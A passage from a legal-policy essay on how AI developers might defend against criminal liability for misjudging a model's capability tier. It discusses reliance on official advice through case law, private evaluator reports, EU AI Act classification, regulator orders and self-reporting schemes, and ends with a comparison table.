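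Most of the difficulty comes from the word "might". A competent engineer knows that training a model to code better can also make it better at hacking, so a prosecutor could argue that she could reasonably have known the training *might* have this effect, whatever her test showed. The requirement to take "all reasonable steps" is also hard to meet in hindsight, because she could nearly always have tried another tool. An honest evaluation that proved wrong would therefore not be enough by itself to protect her from liability. A thorough evaluation using the best methods in general use at the time might be enough, if the court read "might" to mean a serious possibility.

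The outcome could depend on who bears the burden of proof. The draft requires an individual to "show" the defence, which is less clear than "prove". In *Shepherd v The Information Commissioner* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that a data-protection defence for a person who "shows" certain facts imposed only an evidential burden. Based on that decision and the life sentence, the engineer has a good argument that the prosecution must disprove at least one part of her defence.

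Her employer can't use clause 22, because the defence is for "an individual". If the company relied on the same test, it would have to argue that it wasn't reckless.

### Advice from an official

A developer may try to avoid these arguments by asking the regulator first. American law gives some protection to people who follow an official's mistaken advice. In Raley v. Ohio (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Ohio then prosecuted them for refusing, because a state law had taken that right away. The Supreme Court called this "an indefensible sort of entrapment" and reversed convictions for refusals that had followed the advice.

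In Cox v. Louisiana (1965), police let civil rights protesters gather across the street from a courthouse, and the state convicted their leader of demonstrating "near" it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It accepted that a vague word like "near" leaves officials some room to interpret the law on the spot, but held that the state couldn't punish him for relying on the interpretation the police gave him. An AI regulator that told a developer how many successful test attempts count as "can break into" a network would be interpreting a vague term in much the same way.

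United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp. (1973) extended this protection to published regulations. A company had discharged waste into a river without a permit. The Army Corps of Engineers had long treated the relevant law as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The Court held that the law covered other waste too, but that the company must have a chance to prove that the Corps had misled it.

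All three cases concerned mistakes about the law. Suppose the developer had sent its twenty failures to the regulator before release, and the regulator had replied that the model belonged in the lower tier. If the regulator had misread the threshold, the developer would have a strong defence. If the regulator had read the threshold correctly but, like the developer, put too much trust in the test, the mistake would be about the model, and American precedent is less clear on whether the defence would apply. The developer would also need to have told the regulator everything relevant, including any doubts about its tools. The answer would have to come from the right government too, because federal courts have generally refused to let defendants rely on a state official's advice about federal law.

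Canada's version of the defence fits capability evaluations better. In Lévis (City) v. Tétreault (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed a defence for errors of law or of mixed law and fact, and a mistake about a model's tier can fairly be described as the latter. The defendant must have considered the legal consequences, obtained reasonable but mistaken advice from an appropriate official, and relied on it. A company that had driven an unregistered vehicle failed this test because officials had told it only about their practice of sending renewal notices, not whether it could legally drive.

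English law gives narrower protection to people who rely on official advice. In 1965, the High Court held that a woman had committed an offence by not notifying the council that she was looking after other people's children, even though a council officer had mistakenly told her she didn't need to. However, a court can stop a prosecution as an abuse of its process. Judges did this in 1997 for an advertising company that had put up hoardings after council planning officers told it that it didn't need consent. A developer with a clear letter from the regulator would have a reasonable chance of the same result, but it would depend on the judge's view of fairness rather than a defined list of conditions.

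### A clean report from a private evaluator

A private evaluator has no power to declare anything legal. American courts have disagreed about whether licensed gun dealers count as government officials for this purpose. In 1987, a federal appeals court let a man rely on a dealer's assurance that he could buy guns, because the government had licensed the dealer and made it responsible for explaining the rules to buyers. Other appeals courts have refused to treat dealers as officials. No American law currently licenses AI evaluators, but if one did, a developer could make the same argument about relying on an evaluator's assurance.

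The leading companies have nevertheless given outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

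These terms cover access and publication, and a report produced under them does not count as certification that a model belongs in a particular legal tier. An assessor may be examining how well a company monitors its own AI agents, and a good result would show little about whether the model can break into a hospital's network.

A clean evaluation report can be very valuable to a developer at trial. If the offence requires negligence, the developer can use the report to show that independent experts with good tools reached the same conclusion. If it requires recklessness or knowledge, the report helps show that managers sincerely believed the model was in the lower tier. Under strict liability, the report affects only the sentence and perhaps the prosecutor's decision to bring charges.

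The reliability of an outside evaluator's report depends on the access the evaluator was given. The founder of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, hid his use of cheap industrial silicone from a respected German inspection company, which certified the firm's quality system. A French court still sentenced him to four years in prison in 2013. An AI developer that gave evaluators a weakened model would deserve no more protection from a favourable report than he received from the certificate. Even an honest developer takes a risk by inviting outside evaluators, because an unfavourable report would make it much harder to deny knowledge of what they found.

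### Classification by the European Commission

The EU AI Act comes closest to an official ruling on a model's tier, and a criminal statute could copy the procedure in Article 52:

1. **Notification.** The provider notifies the Commission that its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or will meet it, usually because of the compute estimate.
2. **Rebuttal.** With the notification, the provider may argue that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. It must support this with evidence.
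3. **Decision.** If the evidence isn't good enough, the Commission rejects the argument and the model stays in the class.
4. **Designation.** The Commission can also place a model in the class itself, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as compute, benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users.
5. **Reassessment.** A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask it to look again after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons.

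To rebut the presumption, the provider must persuade the decision-maker that it is wrong, and the provider's duties apply in the meantime, so it bears the loss if the presumption is mistaken. This is tolerable when the duties are to test the model and report incidents, but it would be much harsher if the duty were to stop training.

It is unclear whether any provider has tried a rebuttal. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the class, but not the arguments of companies that wanted to stay off it. A provider may also see little point in trying, because it would have to argue that one of the largest models in the world, on which it had spent heavily, isn't especially capable, while marketing the model to customers as highly capable.

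Under this procedure, a provider below the compute threshold can't get a binding decision that its model is outside the class, and the absence of a designation doesn't prove that the model is outside it. This gap would matter more in a criminal law. A legislature could fill it by letting any developer apply for a ruling. The ruling would protect the developer from prosecution until the regulator withdrew it, provided the developer had disclosed all its results. If the ruling was wrong, the public would bear the risk in the meantime. The regulator would also need enough evaluators to rule on a model before it was out of date.

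### Crimes that begin with an order

A legislature can go further and criminalize only the failure to obey a regulator's order. In the hypothetical case, the regulator would send the developer its six successes and order it to add safeguards or withdraw the model by Friday. The developer would be criminally liable only for ignoring that order, not for having misjudged the model in April.

ControlAI's draft contains two such powers. Clause 26 lets the Home Secretary issue a suspension notice to someone who has probably broken the Act or is likely to, provided that continuing the activity creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice lasts for whatever period it specifies. Clause 29 allows an emergency direction when a precursor skill is at or near a level that threatens national security, even if the developer has done nothing wrong. A direction lasts up to six months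 and can be renewed. Under clause 30, disobeying a notice or direction without a reasonable excuse can lead to two years in prison.

A specific order, such as "Stop offering model X to the public", gives almost complete notice of what it prohibits. But clause 26 also allows the minister to specify an activity in terms such as "any work that improves hacking ability", and an order like that would bring back every question about what counts as an improvement.

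The orders in the draft also add to the main offence rather than replace it. A developer that obeys an emergency direction within the hour could still face a life sentence for the training that led to it. To protect developers from this, the legislature would have to allow prison only for disobeying an order, at least for developers who had tested honestly.

A regulator's order can also rest on a flawed test. A developer that thinks this has happened must comply before challenging the order, and the draft creates no right of appeal. The developer could ask a court to review the minister's decision, but judges usually hesitate to question technical judgements about national security. By contrast, British health and safety law lets an employer appeal to a tribunal against an inspector's order to stop dangerous work, although the order normally stays in force during the appeal.

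The main weakness of relying on a regulator's order is delay. The model in the hypothetical case was available for five months before the regulator tested it, and an order would not have helped anyone harmed in that time. If the developer had published the weights, the order would have come too late. Supporters of the bill would say that a law that takes effect only after the regulator notices the danger offers no protection against the superintelligence they fear.

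Orders may still be the part of the bill most likely to become law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support the bill but has not ruled out narrower measures on national security risks. A power to issue orders to particular developers would fit that description better than a general offence with a life sentence.

### Protection for developers who report themselves

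The developer is often the first to discover that it was wrong about what a model can do. If its engineers retest a model and find that it can break into networks after all, a quick report benefits the public but also incriminates the developer. The self-reporting scheme in clause 23 of the draft is meant to solve this problem.

The clause doesn't promise immunity and leaves that question, the most important one, to later regulations. A developer that reported a mistake and then couldn't show that it had taken the prescribed precautions might have given prosecutors the evidence they needed against it. Clause 37 allows the government to use information it obtains under this part of the Act for prosecutions. The draft also allows reduced liability for anyone who helps to expose another person's offence before coming under investigation themselves.

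The whistleblowing clause grants immunity only from prosecution "under this Part", which contains the enforcement rules. The main offence is in an earlier part of the bill, so an engineer who reported her own team might still be prosecuted for it.

Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's more definite policy, a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and fixes it can avoid much of the civil penalty, and the agency generally won't recommend criminal charges. An AI version could give a developer a fixed period to report a changed test result and add safeguards. It should protect only honest mistakes, since otherwise a developer that expected the result could release the model anyway and still be protected by reporting it later.

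### What each device offers

| Device | Certainty for the developer | Delay | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse burden on careful testing | Low before release; good records help at trial | None | A careful developer that can't prove its care |
| Reverse burden on the tier | Very low near the threshold | None | The developer |
| Advice from the regulator | High in Canada if the conditions are met; less certain in the United States and England | Until the regulator answers | Mostly the public, if the developer disclosed everything |
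| Clean report from a private evaluator | Moderate if the crime requires fault; almost none under strict liability | Length of the evaluation | The developer under strict liability; otherwise mostly the public |
| Classification on the EU model | High once the Commission decides; incomplete for models it hasn't examined | Duties apply during a rebuttal | The provider during a mistaken classification; the public if a dangerous model is left out |
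| Crime only after an order | Very high if the order is specific | Until the regulator finds the problem | The public before the order; the developer if the order is mistaken |
| Protection for self-reporting | High only if the law promises immunity on clear conditions | Until the developer finds its mistake | The public before the report; the developer if it falls outside the scheme |
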